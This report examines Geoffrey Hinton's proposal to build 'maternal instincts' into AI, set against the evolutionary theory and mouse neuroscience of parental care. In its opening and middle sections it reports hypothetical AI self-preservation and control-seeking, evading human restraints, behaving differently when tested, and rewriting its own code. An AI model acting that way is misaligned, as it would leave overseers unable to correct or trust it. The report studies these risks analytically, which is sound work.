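# What the biology of parental care implies for building care-like motivation in AI

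## What is being proposed, and what parental care is

In August 2025, at the Ai4 industry conference in Las Vegas, Geoffrey Hinton proposed that developers give AI systems "maternal instincts". Hinton is a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on artificial neural networks. He argued that AI will become much smarter than people and that technology companies' plans to keep it submissive will not work. He would rather have a system that cares about people and continues to care about them after it becomes smarter than they are.

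The idea comes from biology. In many species, adults spend effort and take risks for creatures far weaker than themselves. This behavior evolved through natural selection, in which genes that help their bearers leave descendants become more common, whether or not they improve anyone's welfare. Biologists know a good deal about how parental care works in the brain. They also know that the same animal can look after infants at one time of its life and ignore or attack them at another. Whether this supports Hinton's proposal depends partly on what makes animal care persist or fail, and partly on how closely a trained machine resembles an evolved parent.

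### Hinton's argument

Egan, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI*, quotes Hinton as expecting any smart AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, since both help with almost any other goal. Hinton thinks such a system could get round human restraints about as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with candy. He therefore looks for safety in what the system wants. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*, recalls that some months earlier Hinton had compared AI to a cute tiger cub, whose owner should worry unless he can be very sure that it won't want to kill him when it grows up.

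He then asks where a less intelligent being has ever steered a more intelligent one, and the only case he knows of is a baby and its mother. The baby cannot overpower or outwit her, but she comes when it cries. In an interview with Zhao (2025) that December, Hinton said she comes because she cannot tolerate the sound of the crying, her hormones reward her for nurturing, and she genuinely cares. (Hormones are chemicals that one part of the body releases into the blood and that change how other parts, including the brain, work.) He added that he had held this view for only a few months.

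Hinton describes the mother as "controlled" by her baby, which is a bit strong. A baby can get a feed at three in the morning but has no say in where the family lives. The parent's own aims include the baby's welfare, and that seems to be the part Hinton wants to copy.

A very capable system could presumably alter itself, so developers could not count on its care being permanent. Hinton answers that most caring systems would not want to remove it, because they would not want people to die. The reasoning is that an agent considering a change to its motives has to judge the change by the motives it has now. A mother offered a pill that would end her concern for her child would foresee the child being neglected and refuse the pill. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of his lecture at Queen's University in Canada, reports that he made the same comparison, saying that most mothers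 wouldn't choose to stop caring when their baby cries.

That is a decent argument, but it assumes a system that already cares, so it doesn't help us produce one. It also covers only the deliberate removal of that care. People lose patience, pick up habits and drift apart without deciding to, and a mother who would refuse the pill may still be too exhausted to get up for her child.

Hinton later made both his requirement for AI and his doubts about the proposal clearer. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) quotes him as answering "Not really" when asked in November 2025 whether work on the proposal had begun. He also said then that the system has to care about us more than it cares about itself. In February 2026 a Canadian senator asked him whether lawmakers could do anything to foster maternal instincts in AI. He answered, "We don't even know if it is possible",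 according to the transcript, the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology's *Evidence* (2026). He guessed that 1% of AI researchers, or fewer, work on how people could live with something more intelligent than themselves. In Toronto that April, he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far", as BetaKit reported in *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*. By then he had also proposed that the caring systems protect people from rogue ones.

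In October 2026, Hinton took the idea to Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife. *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE published in ABC Color, contrasted a mother caring for a helpless baby with the more usual picture of an obedient assistant. According to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, he also questioned whether developers could make a protective disposition last in a system able to change its own code. He seemed less certain than he had been in Las Vegas fourteen months earlier, when he answered that question with some confidence, though press reports condense what speakers say, so their wording is weak evidence of a change.

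Others, including the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and the philosopher Paul Thagard, reject the framing altogether. Li wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Thagard points out that computers lack the chemistry and physiology behind a mother's feelings (Boran, 2026, *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles held by privileged men*).

### Parental care in animals

In this report, parental care means behaviour in which an adult spends effort or takes risks to improve a young animal's survival. Most of the detailed evidence comes from rats and mice. Adults build nests, carry stray pups back to them, and groom and nurse the pups. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* (Jamieson and Kohl, 2026) reviews research on the brain systems behind this behaviour.

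In mammals, mothers provide most of the care. Males contribute in only 3–5% of species. Animals other than the parents give some care in 30–50% of species, but their help is regular or indispensable mainly in the 10–20% that breed cooperatively, with whole groups raising the young. Jamieson and Kohl infer that mothers, fathers and helpers probably share one set of brain circuits, which hormones and experience activate differently in each. If they are right, "maternal instinct" is too narrow a name for what Hinton wants to copy, because pregnancy and birth are only one way of activating it.

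The circuits consist of neurons, the cells that carry signals in the brain. Hinton explains in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* that a neuron gets inputs from the senses or, more often, from other neurons, and if it gets enough of them it goes "ping", which becomes an input to the next neuron. A brain's knowledge lies in the strengths of the connections between its neurons.

Many of the neurons that matter for parenting are in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that regulates basic needs such as hunger, thirst and body temperature and controls the release of many hormones. One part of it, the medial preoptic area (MPOA), acts as a hub for caregiving in mammals, but parenting also depends on a wider network that includes circuits for smell, hearing, touch and reward. Other circuits, called anti-parental, suppress care and promote avoidance of infants or attacks on them.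 A single adult's brain can therefore support three responses to an infant: care; neglect, which means failing to give the care it needs without attacking it; and infanticide, the killing of infants by adults of their own species, sometimes their own parents.

### Caring behaviour and care-like motivation

Parental care, so defined, is behaviour that an observer can watch and count. Hinton's hope rests on a care-like motivation behind such behaviour, meaning a lasting tendency to act for another's welfare for its own sake, whether or not anything is felt. According to TU Wien Informatics' *#LiveStream* (2026), the announcement of his October 2026 lecture in Vienna, Hinton sees no reason why AI systems cannot have subjective experiences. But his proposal doesn't need this to be true, because a machine that reliably acted for people's good without feeling anything would be enough.

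Parents with different motivations can usually behave the same way. Suppose one parent wants the baby to be well and another only wants the noise to stop. When the baby cries, both get up and feed it, and it does equally well with either. But if the baby is too ill to cry one night, the first parent finds the silence odd and checks on it, while the second stays asleep.

In his explanation to Zhao, Hinton doesn't distinguish between these motives. A mother who cannot bear crying has a reason to stop hearing it, which she could do by shutting a door. A mother whose hormones reward nurturing has a reason to seek that reward. Only genuine caring is care-like motivation in the sense just given, and the fact that mothers respond to their babies doesn't show how much of their motivation is genuine caring.

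Animal experiments have the same problem. Female rats will press a lever to get access to pups, and Jamieson and Kohl note that in one such test, the rats pressed more often for pups than other rats had for cocaine. This shows that rats strongly want pups, but not whether they want the pups to do well. Pups' distress calls can also be unpleasant to females that have never given birth, and an animal might respond just to make the call stop.

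Hinton told the Canadian senators that people behave differently when they know they are being tested. He called this the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. He thought AI systems were easier than people to examine for bias, because a tester can freeze a network's connections and then measure it. Freezing helps make the results repeatable, but in situations the tester never thought to try, the network can still respond in ways the tester could not have predicted from its earlier answers. Machine-learning researchers call one such failure goal misgeneralisation, which Balogh describes as a system's capabilities carrying over to a new setting while its goal does not.

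### How selection and training shape behaviour

Evolution produced caring behaviour indirectly. Individuals of a species differ slightly in their genes, and some of those differences affect how their brains develop. When a difference leads parents to raise more surviving young, more animals in the next generation carry it. Over thousands of generations, this process gives the brain innate drives, such as a readiness to approach a small squeaking thing and pick it up. The brain that the genes helped build also keeps learning throughout life from its own experience and reward signals, so the genes do not control the animal from moment to moment. Evolution therefore slowly shapes a brain that itself learns faster, within a single lifetime.

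Developers work on something more like the brain itself. An artificial neural network is a large set of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. The developers' software scores the network's output and then adjusts the weights so that the next output will score better. The usual method is gradient descent: for every weight, the software calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. As a formula,

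new weight = old weight − step size × slope,

where the slope is the rate at which the error rises as that weight rises. One round changes very little. Training consists of an enormous number of rounds.

The first long stage of a chatbot's training scores the network on predicting the next word of existing text. Afterwards, as Hinton told the senators, people try to get the chatbot to say inappropriate things and tell it not to. Much of the later training of chatbots, and of simulated agents that move about in artificial worlds, uses reinforcement learning. The system tries actions, receives a number called a reward after them, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever preceded a high number. The reward function is the rule that assigns the number. A reward determines which tendencies learning strengthens, but it need not be anything the system wants or enjoys.

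Natural selection and AI training are both forms of outcome-based selection, meaning that they keep or strengthen whatever produced good measured results, regardless of the motives behind it. If one gene makes a mouse attached to her pups and another makes her hate the sound of squeaking, both may lead her to carry the pups home. If equal numbers of pups then survive, selection does not favor the first gene over the second. Likewise, two networks that give identical, kind answers to a question get the same score, even if only one would still be kind when its answers aren't scored.

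Outcome-based selection could still produce care-like motivation, as natural selection presumably did in human parents. Real concern for the infant may sometimes be the most reliable way to get good results across many situations, and selection over many situations would then tend to produce it. The narrower the range of situations that affect selection or training, the more likely it is that a simpler substitute would work just as well within that range.

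### Four changes that test care

Because motives can't be observed directly, a practical test is to change the circumstances and see whether the recipient still receives care. Care is robust if it still reaches its intended recipient despite changes in the cues, the carer's internal state, the demands of caring or what the carer later learns. This definition concerns results, so even a carer with excellent motives can fail to meet it.

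Every carer depends on proxy cues, signals that stand in for how another creature is doing, because carers have no direct access to that. The sound from a baby monitor is one such cue, and it can mislead a father in two ways. If the monitor's battery dies overnight, his daughter may cry alone for an hour, even though he loves her as much as he did that evening. If the monitor picks up a recording of a crying baby, he will get out of bed for nothing.

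A carer's internal state, such as hunger, stress or hormone levels, can change while the infant and its needs stay the same. A mother who calmly wipes up spilt juice on Saturday might shout about it on Thursday, after three bad nights and no lunch.

Care also varies in how much the carer will give up for it. A man might drive his elderly neighbour to a clinic ten minutes away every week, and everyone calls him devoted. If the clinic moves two hours away and he stops within a month, the earlier lifts showed only that he was willing to make a short drive. Hinton's demand that AI care more about people than about itself requires care that holds even when the system's own interests are at stake.

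Later learning is harder to notice because it works slowly. A new nurse answers every call bell at once, but her hospital grades its staff on how promptly they finish their paperwork. Two years later she lets the bells ring, though nobody told her to care less and she may not know that she does. Chatbots can change in a similar way. Hinton told the senators that the training that stops them from saying inappropriate things is "pretty easy to overcome", particularly once a company has released the weights and people can run the model on their own computers. The extreme case is the system he wondered about in Tenerife, which could make such changes to itself by rewriting its own code.

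## Evolutionary theory: when natural selection favours care

*The Evolutionary Loss of Paternal Care* notes that care for the young is relatively rare among animals, though *What are the benefits of parental care?* says it has probably evolved many separate times. Natural selection evidently favours care only when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and biologists can say fairly exactly what that means. Most of the account comes from William Hamilton in 1964 and Robert Trivers in the early 1970s.

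### Hamilton's rule

A gene that makes an animal help others at its own expense ought to die out, because its bearers leave fewer offspring. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, showed why it need not. Relatives inherit copies of the same genes from the ancestors they share, so a helper that loses out itself can still add to the number of copies in the next generation. In the notation biologists now use, the gene spreads if

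rb > c.

Here c is the cost to the helper and b the benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring. Their relatedness, r, is the fraction of the recipient's genes expected to match the helper's through common descent. It is 1 for identical twins, 1/2 for full siblings or for a parent and child, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Selection therefore favours helping a full sibling only if the sibling gains more than two offspring for every one the helper loses. In Hamilton's model, people would die to save more than two brothers, four half-brothers or eight first cousins, but not to save just one other person.

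Selection tends to increase a quantity that Hamilton called inclusive fitness. It is an animal's own reproduction, excluding the effects of help or harm from its neighbours, plus its effects on its relatives' reproduction, each multiplied by r, the animal's relatedness to that relative.

Parental care is the easy case. Older theory already allowed for it, because an animal that spends food and effort on the young it has may leave more adult offspring than one that saves itself for later. The sum is a little different from the one for siblings, though. Let B be the amount by which care raises an infant's chance of surviving, and C the number of later offspring that the parent can expect to lose by giving it. The parent passes half its genes to this infant but also half to each later one, so it gains when ½B > ½C, which is simply B > C. (Halving only B would be a mistake, because a surviving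 infant is one of the parent's own offspring and already counts in full.)

Suppose caring for an infant reduces a parent's later offspring by 0.4 on average, so that ten parents caring for one infant each lose four later offspring between them. In a good season, care raises each infant's chance of survival by 0.6. The ten parents save six infants, and genes for caring spread. In a famine, most infants die whatever their parents do, and care raises the chance of survival by only 0.1. The ten parents then save one infant but still lose four later offspring, so genes for abandoning infants do better.

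A parent is just as closely related to its infant in a famine as in a good season. But an animal that cares for its young in good seasons and abandons them in famines will leave more descendants than one that always cares or never does, so evolved care should be conditional. Jamieson and Kohl likewise say that selection favours care when investing in current offspring adds more to lifetime fitness than spending the same time and energy elsewhere would.

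### What counts as a cost

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had discussed whether a gene for risking one's life to save a drowning child could spread. Hamilton (1964) noted in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* that Haldane had not discussed whether losing the gene with the adult rescuer matters more or less than losing it with the child. Hamilton left that question, and the sacrifices of parents generally, for another time.

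In *Parental Investment and Sexual Selection*, Trivers (1972) defined parental investment as anything a parent puts into one offspring that makes it more likely to survive but leaves the parent less able to invest in others. The size of the investment is that loss to other offspring, regardless of how much energy the parent spends. A bird that drives a predator away from its nest may use hardly any energy, but it could easily be killed, so Trivers counts this as a large investment. Fighting a rival for a mate can be exhausting but doesn't count at all, because it does nothing for the chicks. *What Amphibians Can Teach Us About the Evolution of Parental Care* points out that biologists have used parental investment, effort and expenditure interchangeably, even though the terms have different definitions.

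Trivers also argued that the returns on parental investment must shrink at some point in a breeding season, since otherwise a species would not tend to produce any fixed number of young. Selection therefore acts against parents who care too much as well as those who care too little. Imagine a bird that can make up to three extra feeding trips a day, each of which reduces its expected number of later offspring by 0.1. The first trip raises its chick's chance of survival by 0.3, the second by 0.2 and the third by 0.05. Two trips give the bird a net gain of 0.3 offspring. A third trip helps the chick but reduces the net gain to 0.25, so a gene for making it would spread less than a gene for stopping at two. Selection can favour a parent that dies for its brood, if enough of the young survive as a result. But it does not favour putting the brood first regardless of the loss to the parent's later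 reproduction, and Hinton asks for something closer to that unconditional care from AI.

### Parent-offspring conflict

In 1974 Trivers did the sum again for the infant. An infant's relatedness to itself is 1, and its relatedness to a future full sibling is 1/2. In this bookkeeping sense it values the sibling at half itself, and it gains from care when

B > ½C.

If C is 0.4, the infant gains whenever care adds more than 0.2 to its chance of survival, but the parent gains only if care adds more than 0.4. In a season when care adds 0.3, the parent does better by stopping, while the infant does better if the parent continues.

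| Season | Gain in infant's survival (B) | Parent's balance (B − C) | Infant's balance (B − ½C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.6 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Middling | 0.3 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Famine | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

In the famine there is no conflict between parent and infant, because even the infant's genes do better, on average, if the parent saves itself for a later brood. But if the later young will have a different father, the infant is related to them by only 1/4, so it gains from any care that adds more than 0.1. The famine is then a break-even case for the infant.

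An infant can't force a much larger parent to feed it, so Trivers expected it to use signals, such as crying as if it were hungrier than it is. Selection should then favour parents who discount some of the crying. Hinton describes the mother as controlled by her baby, but on this account the baby's crying and the mother's response evolved partly in conflict with each other.

It is harder to say whether parents or offspring win this conflict. Godfray (1995), in *Evolutionary theory of parent-offspring conflict*, wrote that it was unclear how the genetic conflict shows up in behaviour, and that many people were dissatisfied with how few testable predictions the theory had provided. Sometimes the young seem to win. Sahm, Prang and Steiger (2022), in *Parent–offspring conflict and its outcome under uni-and biparental care*, found that burying beetle mothers kept caring for small broods when they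 would have had more offspring by starting again.

### What care should depend on

If B and C determine whether selection favours care, care should vary with anything that changes them. The infant's prospects matter most directly, because B is the difference care makes to them. B is low for a sickly infant that will die anyway, but also for a sturdy one that can already feed itself. Parents may also have to commit before they know what B will be. Many hawks have one more nestling than they can normally rear, which Hamilton interpreted as a bet on a good season.

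The food supply affects both how much care helps an infant and how much it harms the parent. In a famine, a meal may not save the infant, and a hungry parent loses more by giving it away. But a milder shortage can favour care if infants would starve alone and survive with help. *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) reports that simple simulated agents evolved to feed infants more, and to favour their own offspring more, when a meal made more difference to how long an infant lived.

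C depends on the parent's remaining chances to breed, so it is high for a young adult with many breeding seasons ahead and low for an old one. Once an animal can no longer breed, C is zero, and Hamilton expected its behaviour to be entirely altruistic. His example was a study of moths. Camouflaged moths die soon after breeding, which protects their neighbours, because a predator that finds one learns what to look for. Moths with warning colours live longer, which also helps their neighbours, because a predator that tries one learns to leave the rest alone.

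C is also high for a parent that could soon breed with another partner, and Trivers used this to explain desertion. A male that leaves straight after mating loses very little if the brood fails. If the female raises some of the young alone, he has those as well as any he fathers elsewhere. The deserted female can carry on alone, try to get another male to help, or abandon or eat the eggs and start again. Trivers thought the partner that had invested more so far would be more likely to stay because it had more to lose.

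Biologists use the term "Concorde fallacy" for the idea that a parent should keep caring for its young because of the effort it has already put in. The name comes from the supersonic airliner that governments kept funding because they had already spent so much on it. A parent can't recover its past effort whether it stays or leaves. A half-grown chick may still be a better prospect than a new egg because it needs less further care.

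Finally, the infant may not be the carer's own. If a male is the father with probability p, his expected gain from caring is pB. In the good season, a male certain of his paternity gains 0.6 by caring and loses 0.4. If p is one half, he gains 0.3 and does better to leave. He breaks even when p is two thirds. *Biparental Care in Insects* reports two reasons the biologist David Queller gave for why males provide less care than females. One is this uncertainty about paternity. The other is that some males are consistently more likely to mate than others, so the more successful males give up more by staying to care.

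However, the calculation assumes that the male would be surer of his later offspring than of his current ones. If he is equally unsure of both, p multiplies both sides and cancels out. So it isn't too surprising that theoretical models disagree. *Sex differences in avian parental care patterns vary across the breeding cycle* reports that, in these models, paternity can have a positive effect on care, a negative effect or none.

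### Proxy cues and the errors they cause

Animals can't inspect each other's genes, so they have to rely on proxy cues. Hamilton argued that selection favours genes that make helping depend on any cue that tends to accompany relatedness. An animal might do quite well just by being more generous near its home. He compared this to a seed that germinates only after frost, warmth and moisture, which together have usually meant that a seedling would survive. *To eat or to care?*, a study of male poison frogs, separates direct cues to parentage, such as an infant's smell, call or appearance, from indirect ones, such as where it is or how long ago it hatched.

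Parents need better cues for recognising their young when they would otherwise care for the wrong ones more often. Hamilton drew on observations of herring gulls, which accept strange chicks for the first two or three days after hatching but drive them away by the end of the first week, roughly when chicks begin to wander between nests. Noddies, terns that nest in trees, never learn to recognise their young, while sooty terns, which nest on the ground, learn within four days. Gulls are even less particular about eggs and will sit on very crude substitutes if the shape and colour are about right. This does them little harm, because eggs don't wander. Birds whose nests cuckoos lay in are much fussier about eggs.

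Better recognition of strangers can also leave a parent worse off. Suppose that one in a hundred chicks in a gull's nest is a stranger in a good season, with B at 0.6 and C at 0.4. A gull that feeds every chick loses 0.4 later offspring per hundred chicks. A more suspicious gull never feeds the stranger but mistakenly rejects five of its own chicks. Feeding each of those five would have brought a net gain of 0.2, so the suspicious gull loses 1.0, which is more than the gull that feeds every chick loses.

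A parent can therefore make two kinds of mistake, caring for another animal's young and rejecting its own, and guarding against one tends to make the other more common. Trivers describes two neighbouring pairs of wrens whose young, six in all, left their nests at the same time. The parents couldn't tell the young apart, so both pairs fed all six. Then one pair left to raise another brood, and the other went on feeding them all.

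Hamilton attributed cases such as birds feeding the young of another species to "biological error", meaning roughly a rare event in an unusual situation. He was less sure how to explain emperor penguins, which are reportedly eager to foster after they lose a chick. He suggested that a parent at that stage might be worse off without a chick to keep warm against, but wondered whether observers had understood the behaviour correctly.

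These errors matter for robust care because selection can favour a proxy cue that was right often enough in the past, but cannot prepare a parent for surroundings its ancestors never met. When the cue no longer indicates kinship, a parent can follow the same rule as carefully as before and feed the wrong infant.

### What the theory leaves open

Hamilton derived his rule for a simplified organism that breeds once, and he described his more general statement of the principle as unrigorous. The simple form of the rule also assumes that the effects of helping add up in a straight line. Often they won't, since a second meal may do an infant much less good than the first. For such cases van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, adds further terms. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a commentary on the paper, gives an example in which the benefit follows a curve:

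b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ > c,

where b₁ measures the straight-line part of the effect and b₂ the part that depends on the square of the amount of help, each with its own r. The University of Amsterdam's *The science of sacrifice* (2025) presents this as resolving one of the biggest theoretical disputes in evolutionary biology. The assessment that the journal eLife printed with the paper is cooler and calls the work valuable but "not entirely new".

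For parental care, the shortage of measurements is probably a bigger problem than the algebra. The 0.6 and 0.4 above are invented. *Testing Cost-Benefit Models of Parental Care Evolution Using Lizard Populations* explains that researchers can measure infants' survival fairly easily, but that the costs to parents' own survival and later breeding are much harder to detect. The shapes of the cost and benefit curves are unknown. A biologist who sees a parent abandon its young can therefore nearly always say that C must have exceeded B, and the theory can be tested only when somebody predicts in advance which parents will leave.

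Even with perfect measurements, we could not tell from the sum what motivates the parent. Hamilton was careful to write that an animal "will seem to value" its neighbours' fitness according to relatedness, and Trivers said he used the language of strategy and decision purely for convenience.

Trivers gave the example of the red-necked phalarope, a wading bird in which the male alone sits on the eggs and looks after the chicks. The biologist Niko Tinbergen watched a female court a male who already had eggs to look after. For several days, she flew off each time he responded. Tinbergen then destroyed the eggs, and within half a day the female mated with the male, who went on to brood her eggs. Tinbergen had attributed her earlier behaviour to an instinct that rose and fell in strength. Trivers suggested that it tested whether the male was free to care for her eggs. Both could be right, because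 Tinbergen was describing what drove the bird and Trivers was describing what the behaviour was good for.

Feeding an infant doesn't by itself show concern for it. The agents that Taylor-Davies and colleagues simulated evolved to feed their young, even though they ran on small neural networks that learned nothing during their lives. Abandoning an infant doesn't prove a lack of concern either. In a famine, one mother might leave because hunger has switched off her interest in the infant, while another might be as attached as ever but too weak to return.

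## Laboratory experiments on the brain circuits for care and attack

Watching a parent abandon its young doesn't show whether it has lost interest in them or run out of strength. In mice and rats, biologists can investigate further by destroying, activating or recording from particular neurons. In many of these experiments, the experimenter first puts a few unfamiliar pups in an adult's cage and watches whether the adult carries them to its nest, ignores them or bites them. In the usual laboratory strains of mice, virgin females mostly look after the pups and virgin males mostly attack them.

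### From the senses to the amygdala

An adult mouse first detects a pup from a distance, by its smell and ultrasonic calls. Up close, it also relies on touch and on chemicals that don't drift through the air, including some in the pup's saliva. The vomeronasal organ, a separate sense organ in the nose, detects these chemicals when the adult makes contact with the pup.

In the 1950s Frank Beach and Julian Jaynes tested which of these senses mother rats need. Jamieson and Kohl report that losing one sense had little effect on how the mothers responded to pups, but losing two or more strongly impaired their responses. So a mother can still find a silent pup by its smell. The senses are not fully interchangeable, though. In mice, damage to the main smell system alone impairs pup retrieval. Numbing the skin around a mother rat's mouth also impairs it, perhaps partly because she can't feel what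 she is picking up.

Responding to several cues lets an animal care for a pup even when one cue is missing. It does little to prevent care for the wrong pup, since a stranger's pup also squeaks, smells and feels like a pup.

The signals from both smell systems meet in the medial amygdala, part of a deep brain region that helps give sensations their emotional meaning. From there they travel to the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis (BNST), a neighbouring structure with strong links to the hypothalamus. Jamieson and Kohl think the BNST is particularly important in turning the detection of a pup into a motive to respond. In mother rats, damaging the BNST or silencing it with drugs disrupts care.

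The medial amygdala can promote either care or attack. Damaging it led male rats that had been killing pups to care for them instead, which by itself would suggest that the region promotes only attack. In male mice, however, the effect depended on the strength of activation. When researchers weakly activated one group of neurons in the region, the males groomed pups, and when they strongly activated the same group, the males sometimes killed them. The effect of a group of neurons can therefore depend on how strongly it fires as well as on its location.

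In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behavior*, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) tested how the vomeronasal organ affects the way mice treat pups. They used mice that lacked Trpc2, a gene the organ needs to work. They put each adult with four unrelated pups, one to three days old, and stopped the test as soon as the adult wounded one. Virgin males with the working gene typically attacked, while those without it attacked far less, and many carried the pups to the nest, crouched over them and groomed them. These males had never mated, so their brains must already have contained most of what caring requires, which vomeronasal signals normally suppress in virgin males.

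Surgically removing the vomeronasal organ has the same effect on males as the missing gene, so changes in brain development from lacking the gene since birth are unlikely to be the main explanation. Males without the gene still gave less care than females without it, so the organ does not account for the whole difference between the sexes.

### Removing and activating galanin neurons

The next stage is the MPOA, the hub for caregiving in the hypothalamus. Early evidence for its role came from lesioning, which means destroying a small piece of brain tissue and seeing what the animal can no longer do. Female rats with MPOA lesions stop retrieving pups, grooming them and building nests, although they still move and perceive more or less normally. Researchers have since replicated this in mice, marmosets and sheep. A lesion can show that an animal needs a piece of tissue for care, but it destroys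 every kind of cell there. As Scientific American explained, lesion studies therefore left open which cell types mattered and how they were connected.

Wu and colleagues looked for the neurons involved in parenting by tracking c-fos, a gene that neurons switch on when they have been very active. After contact with pups, many MPOA neurons had switched on c-fos in fathers, caring virgin females and males without vomeronasal sensing, but not in ordinary virgin males. Mating also activated the MPOA, so the researchers gave some animals two short episodes of parenting or mating, half an hour apart, to see whether the same cells were active in both. About 70% of the active cells overlapped when both episodes were of the same behaviour, but only 20–30% did when one was parenting and the other mating.

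Many of the parenting cells contained galanin, a small molecule that neurons use for signalling. Galanin was the best marker the team found, but only 33–44% of the neurons active during parenting contained it, depending on the group of animals, and only 17–27% of the galanin neurons were active. These measurements also show only that the neurons fired while the animal was caring for pups. The firing might have been a result of the behaviour rather than its cause.

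To test whether care depended on the galanin neurons, the researchers killed many of them by genetic ablation, which is more selective than a lesion. They injected a virus carrying the gene for a diphtheria toxin into the MPOA of mice bred so that only galanin neurons could switch the gene on. About 60% of the MPOA's galanin neurons died, while neighbouring cells of another type survived. The controls were littermates that received the same injection but could not switch the gene on.

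Virgin females that had lost more than half of these neurons cared for pups much less, and some began attacking them. Every control mother retrieved all four of her pups in a ten-minute test, but most mothers with heavy losses did not. Among males tested after their mates had given birth, 9 of 12 controls were paternal, compared with 2 of 14 males with heavy losses. Killing about 70% of a different group of MPOA neurons in other males did not affect their parenting, so neither the injection nor a general loss of MPOA neurons can explain the result.

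Researchers can use optogenetics to test whether firing in these neurons is enough to change behaviour. They give chosen neurons the gene for a light-sensitive protein and implant an optical fibre above them, so that a flash of light makes the neurons fire. Wu and colleagues selected males that attacked pups and switched the light on for a few seconds whenever a male's snout touched a pup. Six virgin males attacked in 18 of 19 trials without light, but did not attack in 16 of 18 trials with it, and groomed the pups instead.

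The light produced grooming but not retrieving, nest building or crouching. Fathers, tested with pups that weren't their own, groomed them more under the light but crouched over them less, which would probably leave a cold pup worse off. The stimulation also made males run about more and fight other males less.

Light can also silence neurons, using a different protein, and it acts quickly enough for researchers to see at which points in a behaviour the neurons matter. *Reproductive function and behaviors* describes an experiment that silenced MPOA neurons with a receptor for the hormone oestrogen, a group that includes about 80% of the galanin neurons. Silencing them after a female had started towards a pup interfered with contact, and silencing them during a retrieval interfered with finishing it. Silencing them once she had settled over the pups had no effect.

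Even so, these neurons are not only for parenting. *Parenting*, an earlier review, argues that no single population of neurons can be strictly necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, because behaviour depends on activity across the whole brain. In *Paternal behavior is controlled by preoptic Trpc5 neurons*, activating the oestrogen-sensitive neurons in virgin males reduced attacks on pups but also gradually lowered the males' body temperature, so the researchers had to finish the behavioural tests before the animals got too cold.

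### Separate outputs for separate parts of care

Looking after a pup involves wanting to reach it, doing the right things on arrival and leaving other activities alone. Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018), in *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, found that different galanin neurons contribute to these parts of care. The galanin neurons receive direct connections from more than 20 brain areas and project to about 20, but most seem to signal to only one of the main targets. They therefore form largely separate pools, which the researchers could study one at a time.

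The team recorded activity with fibre photometry, giving neurons a protein that glows more brightly when the cells are active and measuring the glow through an optical fibre while the mice moved. Across the whole galanin population, activity rose when an adult sniffed, groomed or carried pups. It did not rise when the adult built a nest or crouched quietly over the pups, and contact with other adults had little effect. The researchers then recorded from three pools separately, and activated or silenced each with light.

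| Where the neurons send signals | When they were active | Effect of activating them | Effect of silencing them in virgin females |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periaqueductal grey, a midbrain area that helps to produce instinctive movements | Grooming pups | More grooming of pups; fewer attacks by virgin males | Less grooming of pups |
| Ventral tegmental area, a source of dopamine | No significant change | More climbing over a barrier to reach pups | Less climbing |
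| Medial amygdala | Most episodes of care | Less fighting between males; less sniffing of a male intruder by females | No effect on care or on responses to an intruder |

The recordings alone would have been misleading. The pool that sends signals to the medial amygdala was active during most episodes of care, yet activating it did not make the mice better parents. The pool that sends signals to the ventral tegmental area hardly responded during care, but activating it made mice work harder to get to the pups. Researchers therefore need recording to learn what neurons normally do and stimulation to learn what effects they can have.

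Stimulating the ventral tegmental pool made virgin males climb the barrier to the pups more often, but they still attacked them. The climbing alone would have looked like devotion. In a mouse's brain, wanting to reach an infant is evidently separate from treating it well. Kohl and colleagues point out that in natural conditions the galanin neurons fire when the animal is behaving parentally, so the two normally go together.

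The maternal actions themselves depend on areas lower in the brain. In nursing rats, damage towards the front of the periaqueductal grey disrupts pup retrieval, while damage further back interferes with their arched nursing posture. The brain's outer layer also helps to organise the sequence, since rats with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex have trouble putting maternal actions in order.

### What pups are worth to a rat

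Rats will press a lever to get pups, and in one test they did so more often than for cocaine. The dopamine system probably explains much of this. Dopamine is a signalling chemical that helps animals learn what is worth doing and makes them willing to put effort into it. Jamieson and Kohl describe a long-standing account in which the MPOA activates the ventral tegmental area when a pup is near. The ventral tegmental area then releases dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, further forward in the brain, which makes the adult want to approach the pup.

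Several experiments fit this account. Depleting dopamine makes mother rats less responsive to pups and disrupts retrieval. Blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens reduces retrieving and grooming, though in one such experiment the mothers nursed more. Reduced dopamine signaling seems to affect active care more than the care a mother can give lying still.

Dopamine also affects what an animal learns. In virgin female mice that spent time with pups, dopamine neurons fired most strongly during contact with a pup, and the response shrank as the females got better at retrieving pups. When researchers silenced the neurons during contact, the females retrieved pups less well later. This is close to how reinforcement learning works in machines, where a reward that is better than expected strengthens the behavior that came before it, and a fully expected reward changes little.

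Unpleasant feelings may also contribute to parental care. Pups' distress calls activate a pathway from the BNST to the lateral habenula, where neurons signalled something negative in these experiments. Those neurons are also active while a female retrieves the pup, and damaging or silencing the habenula in first-time mothers disrupts both retrieval and nest building.

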